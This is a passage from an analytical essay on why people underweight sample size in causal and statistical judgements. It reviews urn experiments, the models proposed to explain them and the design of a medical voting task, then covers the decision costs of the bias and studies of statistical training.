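to a person who thinks this way. If such a person applied the same reasoning separately to each group in the large drug trial, then with ψ = 10 the thousand people in each group would be worth about 11. That is hardly more than the ten in each group of the small trial.

The same formula fits Kim and colleagues' chart readers surprisingly well, though only with a higher ψ. At ψ = 54, a sample of 158 is equivalent to 41 cases and a sample of 750,000 to 55. The observed medians were 41 and 52. Two medians are a weak test of a model with one adjustable number, and the two groups judged different topics, but the model does predict that responses level off this completely.

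Evidence from gambling also suggests that people really hold such expectations. Students considered 150 rounds of a bet with a 90 per cent chance of winning 10 cents and a 10 per cent chance of losing 50 cents. On average they estimated the chance of losing money overall at 24 per cent, but it is actually 0.3 per cent. Only 49 per cent accepted the repeated bet, but 90 per cent said they would accept a single bet with the same distribution of total winnings as the 150 rounds.

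The model predicts correct inference from a single observation, but the meta-analysis found that people's log odds in that case were only about 0.7 of the correct value (0.86 in paid experiments). The model also can't easily account for the deck problem. With ψ = 7, the lowest value in the estimated range, its ceiling for those decks is 83 per cent, well above the median answer of 70 per cent.

The third problem is that people may not hold the mistaken belief at all. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer proposed that, when asked how averages vary from sample to sample, people describe how individuals vary within a sample. In one experiment, participants drew the same distribution for the average height of 20 soldiers as for the average of 200. Others, asked about the heights of individual soldiers, drew nearly the same curves. If the proposal is right, the first group misunderstood the question, and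 their answers are weak evidence of how they would interpret a large trial. Benjamin and colleagues reply, in effect, that people's conclusions from data are close to what Bayes' rule gives when applied to the distributions they describe, apart from their neglect of priors.

### Shrinking large numbers

Perhaps people reason well but perceive large numbers as smaller than they are, as Kale and colleagues suggested for their icon arrays. People can track up to about four objects exactly and represent larger numbers only approximately. If a sample's perceived size grows as a power of its true size, with an exponent below one, the log odds grow with the same exponent. The exponent of 0.41 from the urn experiments would then describe how people perceive number. A sample of 1,000 would seem only about 2.6 times as large as one of 100.

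Under this account, belief keeps rising with the sample, more and more slowly, but never reaches a ceiling. The chart readers' judgements don't fit that. Between 158 and 750,000 people, an exponent of 0.41 would multiply the implied sample by about 32, but it rose by only a quarter. This could be because the icons gave them no number to perceive. That explanation doesn't work for the deck problem, which printed the counts. Its largest sample had 60 cards, and most adults know how much more 60 is than 6.

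Misperceived numbers could still matter in displays that show every person as a dot, but they should matter much less in text, where a reader can see that one denominator has an extra zero. Text tables also produced a weaker response to larger samples in the task about the gene, so perception is unlikely to be the main cause.

### A handful of mental samples

People might judge a probability by recalling or imagining a few instances and counting. *How many instances come to mind when making probability estimates?* estimated the number of instances from how much people's judgements varied, because repeated answers should vary a lot when each is based on few instances. Under two established models of probability judgement, the estimate was fewer than ten.

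How this affects the response to data depends on what people sample. Suppose they sample conclusions. They look at the trial, correctly conclude that the drug has a 90 per cent chance of working, imagine eight possibilities drawn from that belief, and report the share in which the drug works. Individual answers will be noisy, but their average will be 90 per cent, so sampling conclusions can't by itself create a gap between the average answer and the benchmark.

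Imagining only a few cases can produce the gap if people are cautious about such small samples. Someone who treats eight imagined cases as real data, with a uniform prior, will report (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90 per cent, when the drug works in all eight. Their estimate could then never exceed 90 per cent, however large the actual trial.

People may instead look at only a sample of the data. Someone shown a thousand circles, for example, may look at ten. If 60 per cent of the thousand are red, about 17 per cent of people would see fewer than five red circles in a random ten and so favour the wrong urn. Average belief would stop getting stronger once the data contained more circles than people looked at. Unlike disbelief in the law of large numbers, this explanation predicts that the same person will give noticeably different answers when shown the same data again.

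Kim and colleagues found support for sampled conclusions, but only in small data sets. In their first study, only two of the 50 participants gave a final belief within one percentage point of their own benchmark, yet the group's combined belief was close to the combined benchmark. In large data sets, even the combined belief was too uncertain. Combining beliefs would have averaged out random error between people, so something else must make people too uncertain when the sample is large.

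### Caution about one's own reasoning

People may hedge because they realise that they can't calculate the answer. Economists use the term cognitive uncertainty for doubt about one's own reasoning, as opposed to doubt about the world. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2025) assumes that people know in which direction to change their minds but not by how much. It predicts that they will react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. Augenblick and colleagues found both patterns in abstract experiments, a more naturalistic experiment, sports betting and financial markets.

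Machavariani (2025) simplifies the model, so that people form a noisy estimate of how strong the evidence is and pull it towards a fixed default. One way to write this, with strength measured as the size of the log odds, is

perceived strength = default^(1 − k) × true strength^k

Suppose a neutral reader has a default of 1 and a k of 0.4. Evidence with log odds of 0.25 should make them 56 per cent sure, but they become 64 per cent sure. With log odds of 4, they reach 85 per cent instead of 98. With log odds of 16, they should be almost certain but reach only 95 per cent. As samples grow, belief rises slowly and without a ceiling, as it does when people shrink numbers. The two accounts differ for weak evidence, where only the default makes people overreact.

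A cautious person might instead move each answer part of the way towards 50 per cent on the log-odds scale. The slope would then be low but the same at every sample size. Caution could explain a slope that falls as samples grow only if people also trusted their reasoning less when the numbers were large.

### Is sample size special?

If people misjudge the strength of evidence in general, we would expect them to underweight other things besides the number of cases. Griffin and Tversky varied one of these, the difference between the two hypotheses. Participants in one of their studies saw 12 flips of a coin and judged which of two kinds of coin it was. In one version, one kind came up heads 60 per cent of the time and the other 25 per cent. In the other version, the rates were 60 and 50 per cent. The table gives the probability that it was the 60 per cent coin.

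| Heads in 12 flips | 60% or 25% coin: correct | Median answer | 60% or 50% coin: correct | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 95% | 60% | 54% | 55% |
| 8 | 98% | 70% | 64% | 66% |
| 9 | 99.8% | 80% | 72% | 75% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 90% | 80% | 85% |

People gave nearly the same answers in both versions. They were far too cautious when the coins were very different and slightly overconfident when the coins were similar. They had neglected how much each flip could tell them. Neglect of sample size can't explain these errors, because there were always 12 flips.

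The meta-analysis supports this. The exponent for how informative each chip is was 0.39, almost the same as the 0.41 for sample size, while the exponent for the proportion in the sample was 0.85. A single default for the overall strength of evidence would make all three exponents equal. People seem to use the proportion almost fully and neglect the other two about equally, so the proportion is special in how much attention it gets.

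*Biases in Belief Updating Within and Across Domains* has a model that allows for this. In the model, people start with a guess, based on experience, about how strong a signal is, and adjust it for each feature only as far as they attend to that feature. If they neglect one feature, they underreact to strong signals and overreact to weak ones, though this pattern may not hold if they neglect several. On this account, the number of patients in a trial would matter too little because readers look at the percentages, and it should matter more if something directs their attention to it. The headache experiments offer some support, since confidence responded more to the number of patients when participants had to think about it before every judgement.

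People don't always underreact, either. Bastianello and Imas (2025), in *Underreaction and Overreaction in Inference and Forecasting*, note that people mostly underreact in experiments where they infer which state of the world produced some signals, but mostly overreact in surveys that ask for economic forecasts. Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024), in *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, combine limited attention with imprecise reasoning and predict overreaction in complex environments. Yet sensitivity was just as low in the gene task as in the simpler treatment task, perhaps because the large samples in both tasks outweighed any effect of complexity.

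People may also fail to compound evidence. Piccione and Rubinstein, in *Failing to correctly aggregate signals*, describe people who don't realise that two weak signals of a rare event can together be strong evidence for it. Suppose an event has a probability of 1 per cent, and a test is ten times as likely to be positive if the event has occurred. One positive result raises the probability to about 9 per cent, and a second, independent one raises it to about 50 per cent. Someone who averages the two results instead of multiplying their likelihood ratios will stay at 9 per cent. Likewise, someone who averages over a thousand patients will get the same percentage as someone who averages over ten thousand. Averaging therefore leads to the same answers as judging by resemblance, but through a different mental process.

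### An experiment to separate the explanations

None of this has had a direct test in a causal task. A good starting point would be trials with the same causal support but different mixtures of effect size and sample size. Suppose that a medicine may cause headaches, that nobody in the untreated group has one, and that both groups are the same size. The earlier formula then gives nearly the same probability of a link for these three results:

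| Headaches among treated patients | Causal support | Probability of a link, from even odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4 of 4 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 10 of 100 | 3.2 | 96% |
| 14 of 1,000 | 3.5 | 97% |

If people misjudge only the overall strength of evidence, their answers should be about the same for all three rows. If they neglect sample size, their confidence should fall steeply from the first row to the last. Confidence would fall in a similar way if people expected causes to be strong. To rule this out, participants would first need to learn, from many past examples, that medicines of this kind range evenly from harmless to certain to cause a headache.

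The second part would divide one large trial into ten small ones with the same total sample size. This would not change the Bayesian benchmark, but under most of the candidate mechanisms it would greatly change people's final belief, provided they revise it after each trial. Urn experiments suggest that they do, since the same chips lead to different final beliefs when they arrive in different batches.

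With the urns of 60 and 40 per cent red chips, splitting a sample into batches could change judgements considerably. Sixty red and forty blue chips should give log odds of 8.1. With ψ = 10, someone who doubts the law of large numbers reaches only 0.7 when the chips arrive together, but 4.2 when they arrive as ten batches of six red and four blue. The person with a default strength of 1 and a k of 0.4 reaches 2.3 with a single batch and 9.2 with ten, which is more than the benchmark. Someone who judges purely by resemblance sees 60 per cent red every time, so they have no reason to change their judgement.

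Each mechanism also calls for a measurement of its own:

| Mechanism | Larger trial, same percentages | Same patients in ten trials | What else to measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resemblance | No change | No change | Whether answers depend only on the percentages |
| Disbelief in the law of large numbers | Belief levels off at a height set by the percentages | Belief rises | How large a gap people expect from a useless drug |
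| Shrunken numbers | Belief rises slowly, with no ceiling | Belief rises | Estimates of the number of patients, from icons and from numerals |
| Sampling from the data | Belief levels off | Belief rises if people look at every trial | How much answers change when the same data return |
| Caution with a default | Belief rises slowly, with no ceiling | Belief rises, perhaps past the benchmark | How sure people are of their own reasoning |

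The question about a useless drug could test whether disbelief in the law of large numbers explains why people doubt large trials. If 45 per cent of patients fall ill with or without the drug, a trial with a thousand people in each group will show a gap of more than five percentage points only about 2 or 3 per cent of the time. Someone with a ψ of 10 would expect such a gap about 80 per cent of the time. If people give roughly the right answer and still doubt the result of a large trial, they must have some other reason.

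Every participant would need to do every part, because two mechanisms could operate in the same person and the group average could hide several types of people. The session would then be long, and careless answers were already a problem in the voting tasks, which took nine minutes. Testing a few dozen people over several days would be better than testing hundreds of crowdworkers once.

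## Could the benchmark or the measurement create part of the gap?

A perfect reasoner in the voting task would also have had a slope far below one in the larger samples, because causal support can keep rising after answers reach the top of the scale. Part of the measured shortfall therefore comes from the answer scale.

### A scale that ends at 99 votes

Participants had 100 votes to divide. If they used whole votes, as would be natural given the question, the strongest answer with finite log odds was 99 to 1, which gives log odds of about 4.6. Causal support can be 18.15 with only 100 cases, for example when 25 of 50 treated people and none of 50 untreated people show an effect. A participant who drew exactly the right conclusion from those data could report only about a quarter of that support.

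Kale and colleagues do not discuss this limit or state how widely their benchmark ranged, but their simulation settings allow an estimate. The estimate uses a hypothetical reader who always knows the exact benchmark probability and votes 99 whenever that probability is above 99 per cent. The slope in the last column is the difference between this reader's answers (in log odds) for a treatment with no effect and for one that prevents 40 per cent of illnesses, divided by the difference in causal support between the two cases.

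| People in the sample | Support, worthless treatment | Support, effective treatment | Perfect reader's slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −1.2 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 500 | −2.0 | 6.5 | 0.78 |
| 1,000 | −2.4 | 13.8 | 0.43 |
| 1,500 | −2.6 | 21 | 0.30 |

So a slope that falls as samples grow is not enough to show that people discount large samples. The perfect reader's slope falls by more than two thirds without any discounting. (The slope of someone who looks only at percentages would fall tenfold.)

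In typical data, the ceiling affects only three of the 16 kinds of data set, but those three account for about four fifths of the variation in the benchmark. A single straight line through the perfect reader's 16 answers would have a slope of about a third. Kale and colleagues fitted a more flexible model whose slopes could vary with the sample size and the difference in illness rates, so the ceiling would have lowered some slopes much more than others.

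The ceiling would also make people look more sensitive to evidence against a treatment than to evidence for it, even if they reasoned perfectly in both directions. With 1,500 people, support for an effective treatment could exceed 30 in a lucky sample. But even if the treated people did worse by three standard errors, which chance rarely produces, support would fall only to about −4, or 2 votes out of 100. The scale therefore covers practically every unfavourable benchmark value but cuts off the most favourable ones.

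The form accepted answers of 0 and 100, but their log odds are infinite, and a regression with normally distributed errors cannot use infinite values. The researchers must have dropped or altered these answers, and the paper does not report which. Dropping them would remove the most confident answers from the data sets where confidence was justified. For a participant who answers 100 for the effective treatment in the largest sample, replacing 100 with 99.5 would give a log odds of 5.3 and a slope of 0.33, while replacing it with 99.9 would give a log odds of 6.9 and a slope of 0.40.

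The bonuses show that the ceiling does not explain the whole gap. A vote of 99 is within the five-point margin for a bonus even when the benchmark is 100, so a participant who read the data perfectly would have earned all 18 bonuses and taken home $6.50, while the average participant took home $2.50.

Another experiment in Kale's dissertation found low slopes that no ceiling could have caused. In it, 622 people looked at charts of a fantasy sports team's predicted scores and estimated how likely the team was to score more with a new player than without. The correct answers ran only from 55 to 95 per cent. Slopes were still below one with all four kinds of chart, and the average error was between 8.6 and 14.8 percentage points when the charts did not mark the means. The task involved neither causes nor sample size, but it shows that people give answers that are too moderate even when the scale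 has room for the right ones.

The simplest check would be to refit the slopes using only data sets whose benchmark lies between, say, 5 and 95 votes. Almost all samples of 100 qualify. If the slopes in those samples are also well below one, the ceiling isn't the cause.

### Averaging likelihoods or averaging their logarithms

Judging by the paper's description, Kale and colleagues may have calculated the benchmark incorrectly. Causal support requires averaging the probabilities of the data and then taking the logarithm. They write that they "averaged log likelihood" over 10,000 draws, which reverses the two steps.

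The order of averaging and taking logarithms matters a great deal. With one injected and one uninjected mouse, the correct likelihood ratio is 2 if only the injected mouse expresses the gene and 1.25 if both do, because the uninjected mouse provides evidence about the background causes. With averaged logarithms, the score is 0.64 in both cases. The uninjected mouse's term has the same average under both graphs and cancels out, so the control group would have no influence, however large it was.

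In the voting task, averaged logarithms would give absurd results. For a typical sample of 1,000 people and a treatment that does nothing, the score would be about 87 in favour of an effect. The score would be positive for all 16 kinds of data set, including those with samples of 100 and a treatment that does nothing.

That makes it unlikely that the researchers used this method. They report adjusting their settings until half of the trials had a benchmark above 50 per cent. Averaging logarithms would have put practically every trial above 50 per cent, while the correct calculation puts seven of the 16 typical data sets above it. The printed algorithm also ends by subtracting the logarithm of the number of draws, which is the last step of the correct method but makes no sense for an average of logarithms. The printed version probably just leaves out the step that turns log likelihoods back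 into likelihoods before adding them. Only the code that produced the benchmark can settle this.

The benchmark may also be imprecise because it is estimated from random draws. As the sample grows, fewer combinations of strengths fit the data, so fewer draws contribute to the average. With 1,500 people, only a handful of the 10,000 draws would fit well enough to affect it. A standard large-sample approximation gives a typical error in causal support of less than 0.1 for samples of 100, but around 0.5 for a worthless treatment in a sample of 1,500. The benchmark for that treatment should be 7 votes, and an error of this size could make it anything from 4 to 11. The 100,000 draws that Griffiths and Tenenbaum used would cut the error by about two thirds.

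These errors are too small to explain the low slopes, since half a unit is little on a benchmark that runs from −3 to 21. An error of that size could matter in a comparison limited to worthless treatments in large samples, where the correct values differ by only a unit or two.

### When a large study may be flawed

Even a correctly computed benchmark might set the wrong standard, because causal support treats chance as the only alternative to a real effect. If a reader also allows for a flaw in the study, such as staff knowing who received the treatment when they record the outcomes, the reader's confidence should level off below certainty as the sample grows. The level depends on how likely the flaw is.

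Let r be the probability that, if the treatment does nothing, the study has a flaw that would produce the same pattern as a real effect. Let B be the usual likelihood ratio, which compares an effect with chance. The data are then as probable under the flaw as under an effect, so

likelihood ratio allowing for a flaw = 1 / (r + (1 − r)/B)

As the sample grows and B becomes very large, the second term in the denominator vanishes and the ratio approaches 1/r. If the reader starts at even odds, the odds can therefore never exceed 1/r. If r is 0.05, the limit is 20 to 1, or a belief of about 95 per cent. For the treatment that prevents 40 per cent of illnesses, this reader would be 73 per cent sure after 100 people and 95 per cent sure after 500, and another million people would add almost nothing.

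Most flaws distort a result rather than produce all of it, and this distortion also limits how informative a large sample can be. Suppose a reader expects bias to shift the estimated difference in illness rates by about five percentage points in either direction, whatever the size of the trial. For the drug trial with illness rates of 30 and 60 per cent and n people in each group, the variance of the estimated difference is 0.45/n from chance plus 0.0025 from bias. A trial with 1,000 people per group is then as informative as an unbiased trial with about 150 per group, and no increase in its size could make it as informative as an unbiased trial with more than 180 per group.

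This has much the same form as disbelief in the law of large numbers, in which people expect every sample to have its own rate. That belief is mistaken for chips drawn at random from an urn, but it can be reasonable for medical studies, depending on how much error people expect. A ψ of 10, within the range that fits the urn experiments, corresponds to expecting each group's illness rate to be off by around 15 percentage points. That is too much error to expect from a competent randomised trial.

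If readers suspect flaws, the number of separate studies should matter more to them than the total number of patients. Two trials with independent flaws and an r of 0.05 each could take the odds to 400 to 1, whereas a single trial of any size can't take them above 20 to 1. Readers could then reasonably be more confident if the same sample were split into ten trials, unless the experimenter made clear that none of the trials could be flawed.

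The instructions for the voting task ruled out such flaws, so r was zero. Someone who capped their belief at 95 per cent was answering a different question from the one asked, perhaps out of a habit that is useful in other settings.

A reader with an r of 0.05 would also have earned every bonus, because they never end up more than five points from the benchmark. Even with an r of 0.2, which caps belief at 83 per cent, a reader would have earned the bonus on about ten of the 16 typical data sets. The average participant earned two, so reasonable suspicion of large studies can explain only a small part of the gap between participants and the benchmark.

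### Closed lists and beliefs that add up to 100

In her commentary on the study, Hullman doubted that people treat a list of explanations as complete, and wondered how easily they can turn their degrees of belief into probabilities that add up to 1. A commenter argued that people may never do this, because a feeling of conviction does not come as a number and converting it into one takes deliberate effort. On this view, people may just judge how well the data fit each of several templates, and those judgements need not add up to any fixed total. The data could seem to fit both graphs well, or neither. Hullman largely accepted the point. She noted that the psychologists who introduced causal support had looked for patterns in people's ratings instead of comparing them directly with Bayesian probabilities, and she called absolute comparisons tricky.

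How much this matters depends on the kind of error. If people make random errors when converting beliefs into votes, their answers scatter but the slope stays about the same, except near the ends of the scale. Someone who means 98 votes and misses by ten can answer 88 but not 108. If half of such answers are 88 and the other half are capped at 99, the average log odds is 3.3 instead of 3.9. A general reluctance to type large numbers would affect the results more, because it would lower the slope across the whole scale.

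Hullman suggested measuring how much noise the translation adds, or reducing it with better incentives. One way to measure it without asking participants to reason from data would be to tell them that a statistician had calculated a 97 per cent chance that the treatment works, and then have them divide their votes. If they typed 85 instead of 97, part of the apparent insensitivity would come from how people use the scale.

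The urn experiments suggest that the format is not the main problem. People's answers were close to correct on average for samples of three and five chips, so they can express a moderate belief as a probability when they have little evidence. But those samples rarely call for extreme answers, so the result does not show how well people express near certainty.

### Did participants have what they needed?

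Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), two of whom worked on the study above, set out a general standard for such experiments in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*. They argue that researchers can call people's judgements biased only if a perfectly rational participant could have worked out the best answer from the information provided. Participants therefore need to know the possible states of the world, the possible responses, the prior probabilities, enough about how the data arise to apply Bayes' rule, and the rule for scoring answers. The paper examines 46 studies of decisions made with AI advice. The standard applied to 39 of them, all of which drew conclusions about flaws in human judgement, but only ten met it in at least one condition.

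The voting task meets much of it, since participants knew the possible explanations and their prior probabilities. But the paper does not report that they were told that every strength from 0 to 100 per cent was equally likely, or that causes combined by the noisy rules. Without those facts, even a perfect reasoner could not have calculated the benchmark. Like other differences in the prior on strength, this matters mainly for the bias results and for data that favour no effect. It matters much less for slopes in large samples.

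The stated prior also did not match the data participants saw. Of the 16 treatments each person judged in the main trials, 12 really worked, and none prevented more than 40 per cent of illnesses. For a typical worthless treatment in a sample of 100, the benchmark is 22 votes for an effect. A reader who knew the actual settings would give it 57, because most of the treatments worked and a small sample cannot rule out a weak effect. In samples of 1,500, the two answers are nearly the same (7 and 6).

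Hullman and colleagues found similar mismatches in some of the studies they reviewed, and warned that these are especially confusing when participants get feedback. Participants in the voting task got no feedback, so they could not discover that most of the treatments worked. Anyone who guessed that most worked would have leaned towards the treatments, but participants leaned against them.

Incentives are the weaker part of the design. Hullman and colleagues recommend a proper scoring rule, which gives people the highest expected payment for reporting what they believe. Such a rule would base payment on whether the treatment worked. The bonus instead rewarded people for matching the researchers' calculation, so someone who was 80 per cent sure that the treatment worked but expected the calculation to give 99 per cent had a financial reason to answer 99.

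They also recommend evaluating answers by the rule that determines the pay. In the voting task, answers of 95 and 99 earned the same bonus when the benchmark was close to 100, but their log odds are 2.9 and 4.6. A participant who always knew the benchmark but typed 95 whenever it was higher would have earned the maximum bonus, yet their slope in samples of 1,500 would have been about 0.23. A proper scoring rule would not fully solve this. Under the common quadratic rule, which penalises the squared distance from the truth, the penalty for answering 95 instead of 100 when a treatment works is only 0.25% of the maximum.

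An experiment may also offer people little reward for using the data. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *The Rational Agent Benchmark for Data Visualization*, propose comparing participants with two rational agents, one who sees the display and one who knows only the prior. The difference between the two agents' scores is the value of the information. In an invented example, people use a weather forecast to decide whether to salt a car park. A rational agent earns 94.3 cents per decision with the forecast and 92 cents without it, so participants have little reason to look at it.

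In the voting task, someone who typed 95 on all 18 trials without looking at the data would have earned five or six bonuses, for a total of $3.25 or $3.50. That is about half of the perfect reader's $6.50, so using the data well was worth a good deal. But it is also more than the $2.50 that the average participant earned. Wu and colleagues point out that when people score below the uninformed agent, one cannot tell from their scores alone that they learned anything from the display.

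Participants did learn something from the data, since the slopes were higher for people who could see the relevant counts than for people who never clicked to reveal them. Nobody had told participants how often the benchmark would be close to 100, so they could not have known that 95 was a good blind guess. Their low earnings are therefore evidence that they were inaccurate, but not that they ignored the data.

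Even in a well-specified task, a low score can have several causes. Hullman and colleagues note that participants may start from a different prior, misread the display, update incorrectly, or choose a response that does not match their belief. They add that participants may have misunderstood the task. One vote per data set is not enough to tell these causes apart. Asking people to read the counts back would measure misreading, and giving them the likelihood ratio would remove the need to judge the strength of the evidence.

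Wu and colleagues ask how well a rational agent could do by seeing only the participants' answers. If people vote 63 whenever the benchmark is 90 and 76 whenever it is 99, their answers are badly scaled, but anyone who knew the pattern could recover the right probabilities. Ada, the invented respondent with a slope of 0.25, answers this way. But someone who looks only at percentages gives the same 65 votes to an effective treatment whether the sample has 100 people or 1,500, and no rescaling can recover the difference.

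Both respondents have low slopes, but only the second has lost the information about sample size. Telling them apart doesn't require people to use the ends of the scale, so the ceiling at 99 votes matters much less. The votes Kale and colleagues collected would be enough for a first attempt at this.

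## What does the gap cost, and what reduces it?

A belief that is too weak does harm only when it leads to a worse choice. Suppose a doctor must decide whether to give the drug from the earlier example to a hundred patients or to wait. Sixty of them will fall ill without it. The drug either halves that number, preventing 30 illnesses, or does nothing, and its side effects are as bad as s illnesses. If p is the probability that the drug works, then

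expected gain from adopting = 30p − s

so the doctor should adopt the drug when p is greater than s/30.

Starting from even odds, p should be 65 per cent after the small trial and almost 100 per cent after the large one. A doctor who looks only at the percentages might settle on 75 per cent after either trial, which gives the small trial too much weight and the large one too little. The losses below are in illnesses per hundred patients, compared with a Bayesian's choice.

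| Side effects (s) | Belief needed to adopt | Loss after the small trial | Loss after the large trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 15 | 50% | 0 | 0 |
| 21 | 70% | 1.5 | 0 |
| 24 | 80% | 0 | 6 |
| 27 | 90% | 0 | 3 |

Most of the entries are zero because the doctor and the Bayesian usually make the same choice even though their beliefs differ. A loss occurs only when the threshold lies between their two beliefs, and it equals 30 times the distance from the threshold to the correct probability. Under-weighting the large trial can therefore cause a larger loss here, because the correct belief is 25 points above the doctor's after the large trial but only ten points below it after the small one. The loss also recurs with every further hundred patients while the doctor waits.

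### Where under-confidence is expensive

Low thresholds for harm are one such case. Suppose a doctor will prescribe a drug only if the probability that it causes a serious side effect is below 5 per cent, and nobody in either arm of a trial has had that side effect. Under the benchmark's uniform prior and even starting odds, the probability falls to 5 per cent with 18 patients per group. Ada, the invented respondent with a slope of 0.25, would need about 130,000 per group, because her slope raises the required odds to the fourth power. A uniform prior gives too little weight to rare side effects, so 18 patients would reassure few doctors. But under any prior, someone like Ada would keep refusing safe drugs long after there was enough evidence to prescribe them.

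Stopping a trial also requires near certainty. Suppose half of the treated patients recover and none of the untreated do, and the researchers will stop once they are 99 per cent sure that the treatment works. The benchmark reaches that point with 16 patients per group, and Ada with about 52. The treatment would have cured about 18 of the 36 extra patients in her control group. Someone whose belief levels off below 99 per cent would never stop the trial.

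When studies of different sizes disagree, neglecting sample size can distort a reader's estimate as well as their confidence in it. Suppose the small trial finds illness rates of 30 per cent with the drug and 60 per cent without it, while a trial with a thousand people per group finds 45 per cent in both. A reader who gives the two trials equal weight will expect the drug to prevent 15 illnesses per hundred patients, but pooling the patients gives an estimate of 0.3. If the side effects per hundred patients are as bad as five illnesses, this reader expects a net gain equivalent to preventing ten illnesses, while the pooled estimate implies a net loss equivalent to nearly five. Ada would do better than this reader because her constant slope shrinks the evidence from every study by the same proportion, so she still favours the right conclusion when the studies are combined.

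### How people weigh real studies and reviews

People trust larger studies more when they are told the sample size. Wiechert, de Groot and colleagues (2026), in *How methodological cues shape trust in psychological research and legal judgements*, gave people invented criminal cases, each with a short summary of a false-memory study that had either about 10 or about 1,000 participants. They ran two experiments on people with doctorates and two on lay readers, with around 90 participants in each. Both groups had more confidence in the finding when the study was large. Every participant saw both sizes, which makes the difference in size hard to miss.

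Judgements of guilt, however, did not change with sample size, although every summary pointed towards the suspect's innocence. Participants may have thought that research on false memory had little bearing on the individual case. Their greater confidence in the study did not affect their decisions about guilt, so a remedy that improves confidence ratings may still leave choices unchanged.

Wiechert and colleagues cite an earlier experiment on 181 science journalists, in which larger samples raised confidence by 0.73 on a scale from −3 to 3. In a preliminary study for *Determinants of Judgments of Explanatory Power*, 42 people read one-line descriptions of studies with different numbers of participants, such as 5 or 500, and thought that results from larger samples applied to more of the population. Like the confidence ratings in the headache experiments, both results show only the direction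 of the response to sample size.

Outside experiments, readers may never look at the sample size. *Lay perceptions of evidence-based information* reports on people with back pain who used a website about treatments. The site gave the number of trials and participants behind each result, but most users did not look. One said he had already accepted the site as "solid". Those who did look often objected to numbers they thought were low, particularly those below 100. Some clinicians also reject small studies. A general internist interviewed for *Influence of research evidence on the use of cardiovascular clinical prediction rules* would not use a tool for predicting heart disease if the sample behind it was very small. Both groups used size to reject small studies, so we can't tell from these reports how much more a study of 10,000 would have persuaded them than a study of 1,000.

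Shoppers face the same problem when they compare products by average rating and number of reviews. In *The Love of Large Numbers Revisited*, Heck, Seiling and Bröder compare a phone case averaging 3.1 stars from 150 reviews with one averaging 3.4 stars from 25. Phone cases average about 3.7 stars, so the 150 reviews are strong evidence that the first case is worse than most, while the second case's low score could more easily be bad luck. A Bayesian shopper would choose the second. In two experiments by Powell and colleagues in 2017, people often chose the product with more reviews even when its score was lower, and Heck and colleagues found the same preference among 244 participants.

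These shoppers responded strongly to the number of reviews, but they treated it as a sign of popularity instead of precision. That can be sensible if earlier buyers knew something the ratings don't show, as Heck and colleagues acknowledge. The shoppers were also faster and more confident when the product with more reviews had the higher score. So drawing attention to sample size is not enough if people take a large number of reviews as a point in a product's favour.

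Researchers may also rely too heavily on sample size. In a survey for *Challenging the N-Heuristic*, 215 psychological scientists ranked a large sample first among nine criteria for judging whether a result would replicate. The paper argues that effect size predicts replication and sample size does not. This conflicts less than it seems to with treating larger samples as better evidence, because causal support depends on both effect size and sample size, and researchers who expect a small effect may recruit more people to find it. A larger sample is better evidence when the percentages are the same, which is rare in real studies.

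### Teaching the law of large numbers

Short lessons can make people think of sample size more often. In *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) trained adults and high-school students for up to 25 minutes. Some read an explanation of the law of large numbers and watched the experimenter draw samples of 1, 4 and 25 gumballs from an urn. Others studied three worked examples from everyday life, and a third group did both. All 347 participants, including the untrained ones, then wrote answers to problems such as whether a few minutes on two slot machines could refute the opinion of an old man who had played them for years.

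| Training | Answers that used a statistical idea | Of these, answers that used it well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 42% | 54% |
| One-sentence definition | 44% | 58% |
| Explanation and urn | 56% | 67% |
| Worked examples | 54% | 66% |
| Both | 64% | 71% |

A reminder of the rule made almost no difference, so the training did more than bring it to mind. Training helped about as much on subjective problems, such as choosing a college, as on problems about lotteries. In a second experiment, with 166 students, matching the worked examples to the kind of problem on the test made little difference.

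But most of these problems test whether people doubt small samples, and in the voting tasks people doubted large samples too much. Training could increase that doubt. On three problems where the sample was large enough, about 16 per cent of trained participants objected that it was too small, compared with about 10 per cent of untrained participants. On one of these problems, people who had studied worked examples made this mistake less often than people who had only read the explanation, probably because one example showed a large sample outweighing a plausible theory. A course meant to correct under-confidence would need more examples like that. It would also need a different test, because Fong and colleagues scored whether people used the idea of sample size, not how far they changed their beliefs.

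Longer education is associated with larger differences in reasoning. Fong and colleagues asked people why a traveller who returns to a restaurant after an excellent first meal is usually disappointed. Only 5 per cent of students who had never taken statistics suggested that the first meal might have been lucky, compared with 80 per cent of scientists at a research laboratory, nearly all of whom had doctorates. These groups differed in many ways besides their training. In *The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning*, Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett compared graduate study in law, medicine, psychology and chemistry. They found large effects for psychology and medicine on tests that covered both statistics and confounded variables.

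Practice without explanation seems to teach something narrower. Bishop, Thompson and Parker (2022), in *Can we shift belief in the ‘Law of Small Numbers’?*, had 100 people with a background in the life or social sciences play an 80-round game. In each round, players saw two groups of ten data points and judged whether they came from populations with the same average. They could answer at once or wait while the groups doubled in size, up to 320 points each. Any real difference was 0.3 standard deviations. Players earned a bonus for answering correctly at the smallest sample size where one answer was 40 times as likely as the other. With a difference that small, the evidence typically reaches that threshold at about 160 points per group, so players usually had to wait for larger samples to earn the bonus.

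Players improved at the game, and 38 per cent said they had learned to wait for larger samples, but their scores on a quiz about sample size did not rise, however much they had improved. A fifth of the participants got none of the six questions on sample size right before training, and only two people got more than four. Bishop and colleagues suggest adding explicit instruction, which fits the earlier finding that an explanation and examples work best together. They also describe research by Yoon and colleagues in which instruction, playing a training game and watching someone else play it each made people more cautious about generalising from a few instances.

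### Showing the right comparison

A display can help people reason about causes without helping them use sample size. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Visualization to Support Visual Causal Inference* tested charts that add a similar comparison group. For example, one chart might show the test scores of students who skipped lunch, a second an equal number of students who ate lunch but were otherwise as similar as possible, and a third everyone else. Each of the 32 participants answered questions with all three charts, with the first chart alone, and with a pair of charts that split the data in two.

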